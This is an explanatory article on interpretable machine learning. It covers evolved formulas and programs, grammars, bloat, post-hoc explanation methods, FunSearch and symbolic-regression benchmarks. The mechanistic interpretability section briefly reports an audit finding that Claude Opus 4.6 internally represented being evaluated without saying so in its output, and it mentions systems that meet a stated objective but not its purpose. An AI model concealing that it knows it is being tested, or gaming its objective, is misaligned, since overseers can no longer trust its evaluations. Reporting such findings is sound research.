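# Interpretable models built with genetic programming and domain-specific languages

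## Explaining a black box or building a readable model

Genetic programming searches for programs or formulas. It varies a population of candidates by mutation and crossover and keeps those that score best. A domain-specific language is a small formal language with operations and inputs chosen for one field, such as image filters for microscopy, or humidity and temperature for a climate model. When genetic programming searches inside such a language, every result is written in terms that people in the field already know. If a result is short enough, they can read, check and change it by hand.

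Researchers want interpretable models because the most successful models in machine learning are hard to read. A neural network computes its output using millions or billions of numerical weights, which a training procedure sets automatically. Looking at the weights tells a person almost nothing about why the network produced a particular output. Such a model is usually called a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) uses the term both for a function too complicated for anyone to follow and for a function that its owner keeps secret.

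There are two ways to give people reasons for a model's output. One is to keep the opaque model and apply a separate method afterwards to explain it, which yields a post-hoc explanation. The other is to restrict the model's form from the start so that people can read the model itself, which makes it interpretable by construction. A small decision tree is the standard example, since a person can follow the exact steps from input to prediction. Zhou and Hu (2023) note in *Evolutionary Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning* that restricting a model's form can reduce its accuracy. A post-hoc explanation leaves accuracy unchanged, but it is a "model of the model" and must be both true to the original and readable itself.

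### LIME and SHAP

Two post-hoc methods come up often. The first, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), explains a single prediction. It generates inputs similar to the original, runs the black box on each of them, and fits a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the input features, to the results. The weights are the explanation. LIME uses only the black box's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model that people can run.

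A linear explanation from LIME can mislead when it is used away from the point it was fitted to. Suppose the hidden model is y = x₁x₂ and a user wants to know why it gave 3 for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Near that point the best linear fit is roughly 3x₁ + x₂ − 3, so x₁ appears to matter three times as much as x₂. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 the fit is roughly x₁ + 3x₂ − 3, which reverses the ranking. Each fit is good near its own point, but the first gives 7 at the second point, where the model gives 3. The weights can also change with the width of the neighbourhood chosen for LIME to sample.

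SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a prediction among the inputs. It borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to split a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the inputs are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the inputs in the set S have their real values and reference values stand in for the rest. With n inputs in the full set N, the share of input i is

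$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Input i's share is the average change in the output when that input is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time. The shares add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the reference output. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so SHAP estimates the shares by sampling and regression.

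The multiplying model outputs 3 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. If the reference value for both inputs is zero, revealing either one alone changes nothing, because the other is still zero. Whichever is revealed second gets the whole 3, so each receives 1.5 on average. The model 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ would receive the same shares for these inputs, so a reader cannot tell from the shares whether the model multiplies or adds. If the reference values are one instead, x₁ gets nothing and x₂ gets 2. When inputs in real data are correlated, swapping in reference values can also create cases that never occur, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment, and the shares then depend on how the black box behaves on those cases.

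### Rudin's argument

Rudin's essay on high-stakes decisions, such as bail, parole and medical treatment, is the standard argument for readable models. She treats an explanation as a second model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, people could use the explanation and throw the black box away. So wherever both remain in use, the explanation must differ from the black box somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which cases.

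Rudin also argues that even a model that matches a black box's outputs may not explain how it works, because two models can reach the same outputs from different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race carried weight in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history both correlate with race, so a linear approximation can make a model that uses only those two look as if it used race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that this happened with COMPAS, though its secrecy makes this hard to confirm.

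An explanation can also be accurate but tell the reader very little. Saliency maps highlight the part of an image that most affected a network's output. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, and the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the evidence for "transverse flute".

Rudin holds that on structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, readable models often predict about as well as black boxes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules from records from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward data, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. The list also needs fewer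 entries, which leaves less room for typing errors. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, well over half of all 130-item questionnaires will contain a mistake.

She adds an example from her own work on electrical failures in New York City. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Accuracy improved more after her team processed the data again, because they could read the models and find faults in the data and in their own assumptions.

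Her account of why good readable models should exist at all is more tentative. A finite dataset usually permits many models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. If that set is large and varied, it probably contains something simple. Finding the simple member is the hard part. CORELS does it by minimising

$$\text{fraction misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

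With λ at 0.01, an extra rule must lower the error by at least one percentage point to be included. CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of the possible lists without examining them, and it found the provably best list for the Broward data in under a minute.

### Replies to Rudin

Rudin's step about imperfect imitation is sound, but it applies to fewer methods than her essay's title suggests. Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, define an explanation as a tool for understanding certain aspects of a model, which need not reproduce all of it. One example is the counterfactual explanation "with an income $5,000 higher, the model would have approved this loan". Anyone can confirm it by running the model, so it cannot be unfaithful. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because many changes would reverse the decision, and the one that the bank reports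 may not be the easiest for that applicant. This is a fair objection to the explanation's usefulness, but it doesn't affect its fidelity. The step about imperfect imitation works best against methods that approximate the model, such as LIME.

She presents her claim about accuracy as empirical. In years of work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not met a high-stakes problem that required a black box. That is one experienced researcher's record, so a new problem still has to be tested. She also warns that machine learning researchers exaggerate the differences between algorithms in their papers because they tune their own method carefully and competing methods carelessly. The warning applies equally to papers that promote readable models. When an evolved formula outperforms a neural network, readers need to know how carefully the network was tuned.

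The claim is weakest for images and language. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, accepts that models of tabular data can be readable without losing accuracy, but does not extend this to images and natural language. Rudin herself grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and that a short list of pixels would explain nothing. For images, she proposes a network with an added final layer that compares parts of a new picture with stored examples, such as the typical head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. The comparisons are steps in the computation rather than an explanation added afterwards, but an ordinary deep network still computes the features behind each comparison, and that part remains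 unreadable.

Zhou and colleagues argue that every problem has some minimum complexity that a model needs to reach a given accuracy. An opaque model is a poor choice when that minimum is low. If it is high, even a carefully built simple model will fail, leaving only post-hoc explanation. Nobody can compute the minimum, so failing to find a simple model may mean that none exists or that the search was too weak. The only way to make progress on the question is to search harder, with better building blocks.

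A readable form does not guarantee understanding. Deep decision trees are too large for readers to follow, and Zapata Gonzalez makes the same point about formulas with many nested terms. Experiments with readers are needed to find out how well people can follow evolved models. Even a reader who understands how a model computes its output may not know what causes the outcome in the world. Suppose advertising increases shop visits, and visits increase sales. A formula may predict sales very well from advertising and visits. A manager who uses it to estimate the effect of more advertising, but leaves the number of visits unchanged, will get the wrong answer because visits would also rise. Rudin agrees that a variable's weight in a purely predictive model is not evidence of cause.

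### Mechanistic interpretability

LIME and SHAP use only a model's inputs and outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal computations, meaning what its units respond to and how they combine to produce behaviour. It is also a post-hoc approach, because it starts from a network already trained without restrictions on its form. But its original aim would have avoided Rudin's first objection, because a complete account of the actual mechanism would describe the model rather than imitate it.

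No one has produced such an account for a large language model. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a plain history of the attempts. Researchers first hoped to find one concept per neuron, but did not. In 2023 they had early success with combinations of neurons, which they called features. By 2024 and 2025, different teams were getting different features out of the same network, and practical uses such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. In September 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written partly by researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set out how much was still unsolved.

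Both of those companies have since changed course. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. They were disappointed with what the ambitious work, including their own, had achieved, and said that most existing techniques struggled with large models and long chains of reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey still argues for looking inside models, because newer ones solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what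 they write catches less, and because investigators of recent misbehaviour need to know what was happening internally.

One tool from this newer phase translates a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The first turns a vector of internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but did not write this in its output. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the team checked its findings with independent methods. Rudin's worry about using a second model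 to explain the first applies fully here.

In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire defended the older ambition, arguing that neurons are far more readable than the field had concluded. For example, a well-known neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts turns out to detect V-shaped contours. In 2023 Cammarata interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, his preliminary estimate is near 90% of neuron poles, where a pole is one direction of a neuron's activity, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. The commentator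 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, thinks the work is important but points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things.

Even if Cammarata's figures are right, labeling most of a network's neurons falls well short of producing a readable model. Nanda worries that such an account would be incomplete, because a neuron that looks harmless may do something quite different in combination with others, and no one can yet rule that out across a whole network. This is hardly a problem for a formula of twenty symbols, because the reader can see every part and how the parts connect.

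### What formulas and programs can express

Evolved formulas and programs have older relatives among the models that are interpretable by construction. Sparse linear models add up a few weighted inputs, as in the point scores that physicians use. Decision trees split cases by one yes-or-no condition after another. Generalised additive models replace each weight with a curve, in the form that Shankar and Cohen (2026), in *Genetic Generalized Additive Models*, give:

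$$y=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{p} f_j(x_j)$$

A reader can plot each curve fⱼ separately and see what its input contributes. Shankar and Cohen used a genetic algorithm to build such models, choosing for each of eight inputs describing Californian housing districts whether to drop it, fit a straight line or fit a curve. In all five runs, the most accurate model found had a lower test error than a standard additive model with a curve for every input. It also had a lower complexity score, although 70% of that score reflects the width of confidence intervals, which has little to do with how easy the model is to read.

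An additive model cannot represent interactions between its inputs. For any sum f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), the outputs at (1,1) and (0,0) together equal the outputs at (1,0) and (0,1) together. For the product x₁x₂, the two totals are 1 and 0, so no choice of curves can reproduce it. An analyst can add the product as an extra input, but only after guessing that it matters. A decision tree can approximate the product in steps of constant value, but finer steps require more branches, whereas a formula can express it in three symbols.

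Formulas can also contain ratios, powers and nested functions, which is how much of physics and engineering is written. Programs can also store an intermediate result and use it twice, apply one image filter to the output of another, repeat a step until some condition holds, or remember an earlier sensor reading when choosing the next action. But the number of possible expressions grows so quickly with the number of inputs and operations that, as Zapata Gonzalez notes, trying them all is infeasible, so people use heuristic methods such as genetic programming. Unlike CORELS, which searches for rule lists, these methods normally can't prove that no shorter or more accurate answer exists.

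## How genetic programming searches a domain-specific language

Every search of this kind starts from a grammar, a short list of rules for building expressions. Here is a very small one:

$$E ::= x \mid E+E \mid E*E$$

An expression E is either the input `x`, the sum of two expressions or the product of two expressions. The primitives are `x`, `+` and `*`. Applying these rules repeatedly produces every expression the search could return, such as `x+x` and `x*(x+x)`. An expression can be drawn as a tree, with operations where it branches and inputs at the leaves. Each operation and each leaf counts as one node. The depth of a tree is the number of steps from its top to its furthest leaf, so `x` has depth 0 and `x+x` has depth 1.

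Let N_d be the number of expressions with depth at most d. Each one is either x alone or one of the two operations applied to an ordered pair of shallower expressions, so

$$N_0=1,\qquad N_{d+1}=1+2N_d^2$$

A language with one input and two binary operations can form 1, 3, 19, 723 and 1,045,459 expression trees at maximum depths of 0 to 4, respectively. At a maximum depth of 5, it can form more than two trillion.

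Many of these expressions compute the same function, as `x+x*x` and `x*x+x` do. Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2024) measured this redundancy in *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, using a more realistic grammar with one input, adjustable constants, the four arithmetic operations, reciprocals and powers. They found 80,407 distinct expressions among about fifty times as many trees of at most 10 nodes. Raising the limit to 12 nodes gave 1,083,803 distinct expressions.

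### From random expressions to an exact formula

Suppose the data are y = 0, 2, 6, 12 for x = 0, 1, 2, 3. The rule that generated them is y = x² + x, but the search receives only these x and y values.

Genetic programming begins with a population of expressions, which it builds by picking rules from the grammar at random. The "grow" method lets a branch end early, and the "full" method extends every branch to the depth limit. John Koza, who established genetic programming around 1990, mixed the two. Many systems still build half the population each way, at several depth limits, so that the first generation contains expression trees of different shapes.

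The next step is to score each expression. For numerical data the usual fitness is the mean squared error over the n data points:

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2$$

The expression `x*x` outputs 0, 1, 4, 9, which misses by 0, 1, 2 and 3, so its error is (0+1+4+9)/4 = 3.5. By the same calculation, `x+x` scores 10 and `x` scores 24.5. This score is the only information the search has about what its user wants, so a carelessly chosen score can lead it to the wrong expression. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from across machine learning in which a system met the stated objective but not the purpose behind it.

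Selection decides which expressions become parents. In a tournament, the program draws a few expressions at random and takes the one with the lowest error, so `x*x` always beats `x+x`. Lexicase selection, discussed in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025), compares candidates on one data point at a time, in random order, and drops those that do worse. At x = 1, `x+x` is exact and `x*x` is off by 1. At x = 3, `x*x` is closer, and at the other two points they tie. Each therefore becomes the parent half the time. The average error doesn't show that `x+x` is exact at x = 1, and `x+x` is the parent the search needs here.

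Crossover replaces a random piece of one parent with a copy of a random piece of another. If the whole of `x*x` replaces the right-hand `x` in `x+x`, the child is `x+x*x`, which has five nodes and an error of zero. Each parent has three nodes, so there are nine equally likely ways to put a piece of `x*x` into `x+x`. Two give the right formula, four give `x+x` back, and the other three give `x` or `x*x`, neither of which is new. Kronberger and colleagues cite an earlier study of logical programs in which more than 75% of crossovers produced no immediately useful change.

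Mutation replaces a random node with a small random subtree. This can restore elements that the population has lost. For example, if no expression contained a multiplication sign, crossover alone could never produce one.

Real formulas also need numbers. Add a leaf c to the grammar, for a constant. Early systems drew constants at random and left evolution to improve them, which works poorly because there are infinitely many values to draw from. Most strong systems now tune the constants of each expression separately. Take `c*x`. With c = 1 its error is 24.5. Least squares gives the best value:

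$$c=\frac{\sum x_iy_i}{\sum x_i^2}=\frac{50}{14}\approx 3.57$$

At that value the error falls to about 1.36, lower than the error of `x*x`, which has the same number of nodes. A system that selects parents before it tunes c may discard a good form because its value of c was bad. But tuning takes computing time and can overfit. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (Nomura, Hamano and Ono, 2026) gives the example exp(exp(cx)), whose output changes greatly with small changes in c.

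The children then replace the old population. Most systems also carry the best expression found so far into the new population so that it isn't lost. The cycle repeats until the error falls below a threshold or the run reaches a set limit. In their shorter runs, Kronberger and colleagues used 100 expressions for 250 generations, or 25,000 evaluations.

### Trading accuracy against size

Zero error does not single out one formula. If the grammar also has a minus sign, `x*x+x+(x-x)` fits the data exactly too, with nine nodes where five would do. Counting nodes as well as errors separates them:

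| Expression | Nodes | Mean squared error | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x` | 1 | 24.5 | Yes |
| `x+x` | 3 | 10 | No, `x*x` is as small and more accurate |
| `x*x` | 3 | 3.5 | Yes |
| `x+x*x` | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| `x*x+x+(x-x)` | 9 | 0 | No, `x+x*x` is as accurate and smaller |

When error is plotted against size in nodes, the Pareto front steps down from (1, 24.5) through (3, 3.5) to (5, 0), and every other expression in the original grammar lies on or above these steps. The user still has to choose a model from the front. Going from one node to three reduces the error by 21, and going from three to five reduces it by another 3.5. If the measurements are noisy, the second reduction might only be a fit to the noise.

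The NSGA-II algorithm, which Deb and colleagues published in 2002, builds this comparison into the search. It keeps the members of the front, then the front of whatever remains, and so on until the next generation is full. If only part of a front fits, it first takes the expressions with no close neighbours in error and size. The population therefore includes both short, rough formulas and long, accurate ones, and the user gets the whole range from a single run.

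### Why evolved programs grow

Unless the search limits or penalizes size, expressions tend to keep growing long after their fitness stops improving. Researchers call this bloat, and the `(x-x)` above is a small example.

Crossover is one cause of program growth. Virgolin, Medvet and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, point out that the usual operators replace or stack whole blocks of a program, which are often large. Several of the methods they examined return models with more than 100 components on average, which in their experience is already too big to interpret. But *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) found steady growth even when the operators added and removed instructions equally often, in experiments with linear genetic programming, where a program is a list of instructions. The paper attributes this growth to selection, which favours larger programs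 because they score better on average.

The simplest remedy is a cap on nodes or depth. Nomura and colleagues give a theoretical reason why it should also improve accuracy on new data. Let m be the number of data points, s the largest permitted number of nodes and T the number of tree structures within the limits. They prove that, with high probability, every permitted expression satisfies

$$\text{error on new data}\le\text{training error}+a\sqrt{\frac{s}{m}}+b\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{m}}+\text{a small remainder}$$

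The factor a grows with the sensitivity of the predictions to the constants, and b grows with an expression's largest possible output. The remainder depends on how much confidence the user wants. A search over more structures is more likely to fit the training data by chance, and the term with T measures that risk. A depth limit D reduces T. Nomura and colleagues estimate that each additional node multiplies the number of tree shapes by 4cos²(π/(D+2)), which is 3 for D = 4 and approaches 4 for very deep trees. The bound covers the worst case and may be loose, as they acknowledge. It explains why depth limits help but can't be used to choose one.

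A gentler remedy is to subtract a penalty for size from the fitness. Aldeia describes a principled version that counts the total units of information needed to write down the formula and its remaining errors. With more data, the errors make up more of this total, so a longer formula becomes easier to justify. An expression often has to get longer before it gets better, and *EvoSpeak* (2025) warns that strong penalties can make the population too uniform or remove a useful block before it ends up in a formula where it helps.

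Algebraic simplification can remove this redundancy. A rule that turns `x-x` into 0, and another that drops the 0, bring the nine-node formula back to five. Somebody has to write such rules, and applying them takes time. Aldeia's method avoids hand-written rules by storing the predictions of subtrees in a lookup table. When a shorter subtree makes nearly the same predictions as a longer one, it replaces the longer one. In his experiments, this produced smaller and more accurate models.

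Some researchers would rather keep part of the redundancy during the search. Changing the minus sign in `x*x+x+(x-x)` to a multiplication sign gives 2x² + x, which other data might require. Reaching that formula from the five-node version, `x*x+x`, would require a whole new branch. Aldeia leaves the question open. For readability, simplifying only the final formula is safe because it removes clutter without affecting the search, but it doesn't reduce the time spent on oversized candidates.

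### Trees and lists of integers

A tree has to repeat any part it uses twice. Cartesian genetic programming avoids this by storing a program as a list of integers that describes a graph, where several nodes can share an input. In the encoding described in *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions* (2026), each function node has one integer for its operation and k integers for the sources of its inputs. Each program output has one integer for the node that supplies it.

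Take k = 2, number the input x as node 0, and let 0 stand for addition and 1 for multiplication. A program with three function nodes and one output then needs ten integers:

$$1\;0\;0\quad|\quad 0\;0\;1\quad|\quad 0\;2\;2\quad|\quad 2$$

Node 1 multiplies node 0 by itself, which gives x². Node 2 adds node 0 and node 1, which gives x + x². Node 3 adds node 2 to itself. The last integer makes node 2 the output.

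*CGP++* (2024) describes how the computer runs the program by working backwards from the output. Node 2 needs nodes 0 and 1, and node 1 needs only node 0. The output doesn't depend on node 3, so that node is inactive and the computer skips it. Mutations can rewrite node 3 for many generations without changing the output. If a later mutation changes the last integer from 2 to 3, node 3 becomes part of the formula in whatever form it then has. In its current form, it would double the output. A tree would need eleven nodes for this doubled function, because `x+x*x` would appear in it twice.

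Cartesian genetic programming usually keeps one parent, makes several mutated copies, and replaces the parent with a copy that scores at least as well. Accepting ties allows the inactive parts of the program to accumulate mutations. The fixed length also limits bloat, as *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) notes. A reader sees only the active nodes, and can name a shared node and read it once.

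### What the language contributes

A formula's variables get their meaning from the language's primitives, not from any of these steps. A climate scientist can ask whether a formula's output should rise with humidity, but can't interpret even the shortest formula if its inputs are the numbered outputs of a neural network's hidden layer.

A grammar can also rule out nonsense by giving each expression a type. In a language for microscopy, a blur filter takes an image and returns an image, while a counting step takes an image and returns a number, so a typed grammar never blurs a count. Units work in the same way. Let d be a distance, t a time and v a speed, and write L, T and V for expressions that measure lengths, times and speeds:

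$$L ::= d \mid L+L \mid V*T\qquad T ::= t \mid T+T \mid L/V\qquad V ::= v \mid V+V \mid L/T$$

Expressions in this language cannot add a distance to a time. If the answer has to be a distance, the language allows 19 candidates of depth at most 2, compared with 2,703 for a grammar that freely combines the same three inputs by addition, multiplication and division. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) lists several branches of genetic programming that use types or grammars to respect units like this.

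The grammar's top rule can encode known facts about the target function. For example, requiring every model to have the form x\*E, where E is finite when x is zero, makes the output zero whenever x is zero, and requiring the form exp(E) keeps the output positive. Some faults, such as division by something that might be zero, are hard to exclude with a grammar. To catch these, a system can use interval arithmetic to compute the range of possible outputs from the ranges of the inputs, and reject the expression if that range is undefined or infinite.

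Each restriction also removes possible answers. In the toy grammar every expression equals 0 at x = 0, because there are no constants. If 1 is added to each y, the data become 1, 3, 7, 13, and no formula in the grammar fits them exactly, however long the search runs. Adding a constant leaf fixes this, but it raises the number of forms of depth at most 4 from about a million to more than 13 billion. In their 2008 textbook *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, Langdon, Poli and McPhee list sufficiency, the requirement that the primitives be able to express a solution, among the things to settle before a run. When nobody knows the solution, choosing the primitives means guessing what form it will take.

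### Missing from the language, or missed by the search?

When genetic programming gives a disappointing result, it is usually unclear whether the search missed a better formula or the language cannot express one. Both problems also make the method unstable, as does the presence of many equivalent expressions in the search space. *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search* (2021) calls it wishful thinking to expect that a small change in the data will change the formula only slightly.

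Kronberger and colleagues listed and fitted every distinct expression, so they could compare what genetic programming found with the best possible result. They used two real datasets with a single input, one on friction in rough pipes and one on the motion of galaxies. In 50 runs per setting, genetic programming never found the best expression on either dataset when expressions were limited to 10 or 12 nodes. On the pipe data with 12 nodes, the best possible error was 0.00146. Their simple program reached 0.00201, and Operon, a much stronger system, reached 0.00168. The search often revisited equivalent expressions. After simplification, only 10 to 20% of the expressions visited in a whole run on the pipe data were distinct. At the 10- and 12-node limits, about half of each generation simplified to a constant.

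Exhaustive search took about five days on 320 processor cores to fit the constants of every expression to the galaxy data, while genetic programming needed far fewer function evaluations. Genetic programming also found a better formula for the pipe data, with an error of 0.00130, when it could use up to 20 nodes, which allows too many expressions to list. A failed run of genetic programming is still weak evidence that no good short formula exists, but researchers can check by exhaustive search when there is one input and the formula has up to a dozen nodes.

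No algorithm can guarantee the best formula quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Virgolin and Pissis proved in 2022 that symbolic regression is NP-hard by showing that any unbounded subset sum problem, already known to be hard, can be rewritten as a symbolic regression problem. The unbounded subset sum problem is to decide whether you can reach a target exactly by adding numbers from a list of whole numbers, using each as often as you like. For example, from 6, 10 and 15 you can make 31 but not 29. In the symbolic regression version, the list becomes one row of data with inputs x₁ = 6, x₂ = 10 and x₃ = 15, the target becomes the value of y, and formulas may use only addition. A formula with zero error then exists exactly when the sum is possible, so `x1+x2+x3` gives 31 but no formula gives 29. A fast method that always found the best formula would therefore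 also quickly solve every unbounded subset sum problem, and thousands of other problems with it.

The proof still holds when free constants are allowed, because a second row, with all inputs and the target equal to zero, forces the constant to be zero and leaves the original problem unchanged. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) finds a limitation in the argument and reaches the same conclusion using a problem about connecting points in a network instead.

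The 2022 hardness proof concerns the worst case, so a given laboratory's dataset may still be easy. The instances in the proof are hard only when the numbers are enormous, because a standard table-filling method solves subset sum in a number of steps proportional to the length of the list times the target. The proof also covers only the problem of minimising training error, with no penalty for size, so it does not show that short or readable formulas are especially hard to find. If the user fixes a maximum length, the number of possible forms grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, although the exponent may be large. The theorem gives a reason to accept methods without guarantees, but it does not show that genetic programming works better than the others.

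### Language models as the source of new variants

Random changes to code rarely improve it, so Google DeepMind's FunSearch uses changes suggested by a language model instead. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) described the system, an early example of LLM-driven program search, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

One of its tasks was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points on an n-dimensional grid, with three values per coordinate, such that no three points lie on a line. The researchers wrote an evaluator that checks a set and counts its points. They also wrote a skeleton, a fixed program that adds points in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line. Only the function that assigns priorities evolves, and it starts by giving every point the same priority.

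In each round, the system draws two priority functions from its database, favouring high scores. It puts them in a prompt in order of score, labelled versions 0 and 1, and adds an empty version 2 for the language model to complete. The evaluator runs what the model writes and discards code that crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid set. Everything else enters the database with its score. The published results took about a million samples.

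The database is split into "islands", populations that evolve separately. Every four hours, the system wipes the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. Within an island, it groups programs with the same score on every test input and favors groups with high scores. Within a group, it favors shorter programs, which mildly discourages bloat.

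FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before, although only four of 140 runs succeeded. Being able to read the evolved programs helped with a related problem, building large cap sets out of smaller ones. One evolved function raised the lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read this function and noticed that it treated four groups of three coordinates symmetrically. They then restricted the search to symmetric solutions, and this smaller search raised the bound to 2.2202.

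FunSearch writes Python, a general-purpose language, so no grammar limits its programs to a field's vocabulary. It instead constrains them through the skeleton, a preference for short code, and the language model's tendency to write as people do. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that the results are easier to read than a list of numbers, which is a weak standard for a program. They also acknowledge that a fixed skeleton may exclude some solutions, as a grammar does.

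One claimed advantage of using language models over older genetic programming is that mutation operators don't have to be designed by hand for every problem. Aldeia sees a drawback: a language model is biased towards patterns in its training data, whereas random changes have no such bias and may explore more widely. The cap set results show that this bias does not prevent discoveries, but they do not show which kind of variation finds more for the same money.

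Users can build stronger readability requirements into the fitness function. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) used FunSearch to evolve small programs that detect events such as collisions in physics simulations. A detector earns points if similar simulations give similar detections and if it finds something that the existing detectors do not. It loses points for long code and slow execution. Another part of the system uses a domain-specific language instead. It turns a goal stated in English into a program that scores attempts to reach that goal.

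## Evolved formulas on shared benchmarks

Symbolic regression researchers long tested their methods on small problems they chose themselves, which made published results hard to compare. In *Where are we now?*, Orzechowski, La Cava and Moore (2018) ran four genetic programming methods and nine standard machine learning methods on nearly 100 shared datasets. The genetic programming methods did well against gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before it. However, the genetic programming methods were also among the slowest tested. This comparison grew into SRBench, a public test suite with open code that researchers have since extended several times.

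SRBench has two parts. The first uses real or simulated datasets that come without a formula. A method learns from some of the rows, and its formula then predicts the rest. The usual accuracy score is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\bigl(y_i-\bar y\bigr)^2}$$

where ȳ is the mean of the y values. A perfect formula scores 1, and one that does no better than always predicting the mean scores 0. Worse formulas get negative scores. Size is the number of nodes in the formula.

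The second part tests whether a method can recover a known formula. Many of the problems come from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. The test compares formulas algebraically, so x(x+1) and x² + x count as the same answer.

### The 2021 edition

*Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 symbolic methods with 7 conventional ones on 252 problems, 122 of which had no given formula. On real-world data, the best symbolic methods were genetic programming systems that also tuned the constants in each formula or chose changes based on what parts of a formula output. According to *SRBench++* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2024), their formulas in many cases predicted about as well as the conventional methods usually considered best for tabular data.

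The formulas were also much smaller. A boosted ensemble often contains hundreds of trees, and a neural network with ten inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units has 1,201 adjustable numbers. Even a bloated formula of 100 nodes is short by comparison. The drawback was running time, and de Franca and colleagues still list slow training among the reasons few people use symbolic regression.

This comparison is better evidence about tree ensembles than about neural networks, because the only network among the seven conventional methods was a multilayer perceptron, the plainest kind. It included none of the networks designed for tabular data.

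Genetic programming had no such lead at recovering known formulas. When the data contained noise, symbolic methods based on deep learning did about as well.

### Objections to the 2021 results

Of the 122 datasets without a given formula, 62 were variants of the Friedman datasets, a family of simulated problems. A method that suited this family would rise in the overall ranking even if it did nothing special on real data. Aldeia found a similar pattern with a new rule for choosing parents. The rule improved results on the synthetic datasets, but on real-world tasks accuracy stayed the same and the method needed more evaluations to reach it.

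In *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, Matsubara and Chiba (2022) objected that the Feynman physics problems sampled each variable uniformly over a standardised range. Real masses and distances can differ by many powers of ten, and a formula that fits a narrow range may fail outside it. Matsubara and Chiba rebuilt 120 of the problems with more realistic ranges and distributions. They also made a second set of 120 with irrelevant variables added, because a scientist rarely knows in advance which measurements matter.

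A third objection concerns size. De Franca and colleagues point out that f(x) + h(x)·g(x), which has eight nodes, can be easier to reason about than the chain f(g(h(x))), which has four. A reader can consider each function of x separately in the longer formula, but in the chain must work out what f does to the output of g, which itself depends on h.

### An expert judges the formulas

The 2022 competition was meant to measure readability more directly. Thirteen teams entered and one withdrew. None saw the test data in advance. Entrants first had to beat plain linear regression on 20 datasets, and two failed.

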